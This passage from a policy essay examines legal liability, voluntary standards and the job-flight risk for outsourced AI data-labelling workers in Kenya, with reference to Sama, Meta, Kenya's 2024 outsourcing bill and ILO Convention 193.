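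A Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024, proposed to make the outsourcing firm, rather than its client, responsible for claims by the firm's workers. Its supporters argued that foreign companies would hesitate to send work to Kenya if another company's employees could sue them, and that legal certainty would bring jobs. Opponents thought the bill would let large technology companies, which have much of the power over outsourced work, escape responsibility for its effects.

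Sama blamed lawsuits for its closure, as supporters of the bill might have predicted. But the closure also shows that a worker's right to sue may be of little use if the outsourcing firm is the only company they can sue. A compromise would make clients liable for unpaid wages and for harm from content they supplied, but not for every dispute between a firm and its staff.

Ratifying Convention 193 would not necessarily rule out a law like this. A direct client such as Meta is probably not a platform, so Article 24 would not make it share responsibility. Even where a platform is involved, a government could assign nearly all the duties to the intermediary and claim to have followed the text. De Stefano would object that the article is meant to prevent such chains of companies from leaving no one responsible.

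### Standards that buyers adopt voluntarily

A developer can promise labellers better conditions without waiting for a law. How much the promise helps them depends largely on who checks it and what happens if a supplier breaks it.

| Standard | Who checks it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's guidelines | The company that adopts them | No set penalty |
| Fairwork's principles | Outside researchers | A lower public score |
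| A developer's supplier code | Usually the developer | Demands for changes, or the end of the contract |

Partnership on AI's guidelines are the most precise about pay, since they explain how to convert a local living wage into a rate per task. But if a developer calculated the rate wrongly, or ignored the guidelines on its next project, workers would have no way to claim the shortfall.

Fairwork is independent, and its assessments led Sama to change some of its practices. But Fairwork could not make Sama keep its promise of one-year contracts, and its researchers depend on the cooperation of the firms they assess.

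Supplier codes have the strongest penalty because the client can withdraw its money, but this also hurts the workers the code may be meant to protect. Meta's decision to drop Sama did not help the people who lost their jobs, whatever standard Meta had in mind.

A better code would require the client to give a supplier time to correct a breach, and to pay the workers' wages for a notice period if the client still left. Three months' pay for the 1,108 people whom Sama made redundant would have cost about $790,000 at the firm's lowest salary. The code would also need to let workers complain directly to the client. Otherwise the client would hear mainly from the supplier, which has a reason to hide its own breaches.

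### Would higher standards drive the work away?

Labelling is easy to move, and critics of stricter rules argue that a country that raises its standards may lose the jobs. Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024 with little warning, and Facebook's moderation work passed from Sama to Majorel. These cases show that companies can move work quickly, but not that they do so because of higher standards. Kenya, for instance, had no minimum wage for labelling when Remotasks left.

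Sama's closure is better evidence for the critics, but the firm had also lost the Meta contract and might have closed even without the lawsuits.

Pay may matter less than critics suppose when a client decides where to send work, especially on small projects. Doubling the minimum take-home pay on Sama's project for OpenAI would have cost about $16,000 before tax for the project's 12,000 hours. Finding and training a new team in another country could easily cost more. For 1,000 people working full time, however, the same rise would cost about $260,000 a month, and a client might well move the work.

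Nobody appears to have measured how many labelling jobs move when a country raises its standards. The experiments on Mechanical Turk tested how workers respond to pay, not how clients do. A useful study would count labelling jobs before and after a legal change, and compare the difference with that in similar countries that had not changed their laws.

The risk that platforms will move work abroad also depends on where a rule applies. The EU's directive protects only work done in the EU, so platforms have some reason to hire elsewhere. If Kenya alone ratified Convention 193, a platform could turn to Uganda. This incentive would weaken if many countries ratified the convention, or if a developer applied one set of standards to all its suppliers, because moving the work would no longer avoid the rules.

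Critics also warn that higher pay will speed up automation. This is plausible for routine labels that a model can already produce well, and higher pay is most likely to eliminate jobs where human and model labels are close in both price and quality. If a model's label costs a tenth of a cent and a person's costs 5 cents, the model is far cheaper whether or not the person gets a rise. A developer that still pays for the human label presumably wants something the model can't supply, such as a local speaker's judgement or a check on the model itself.
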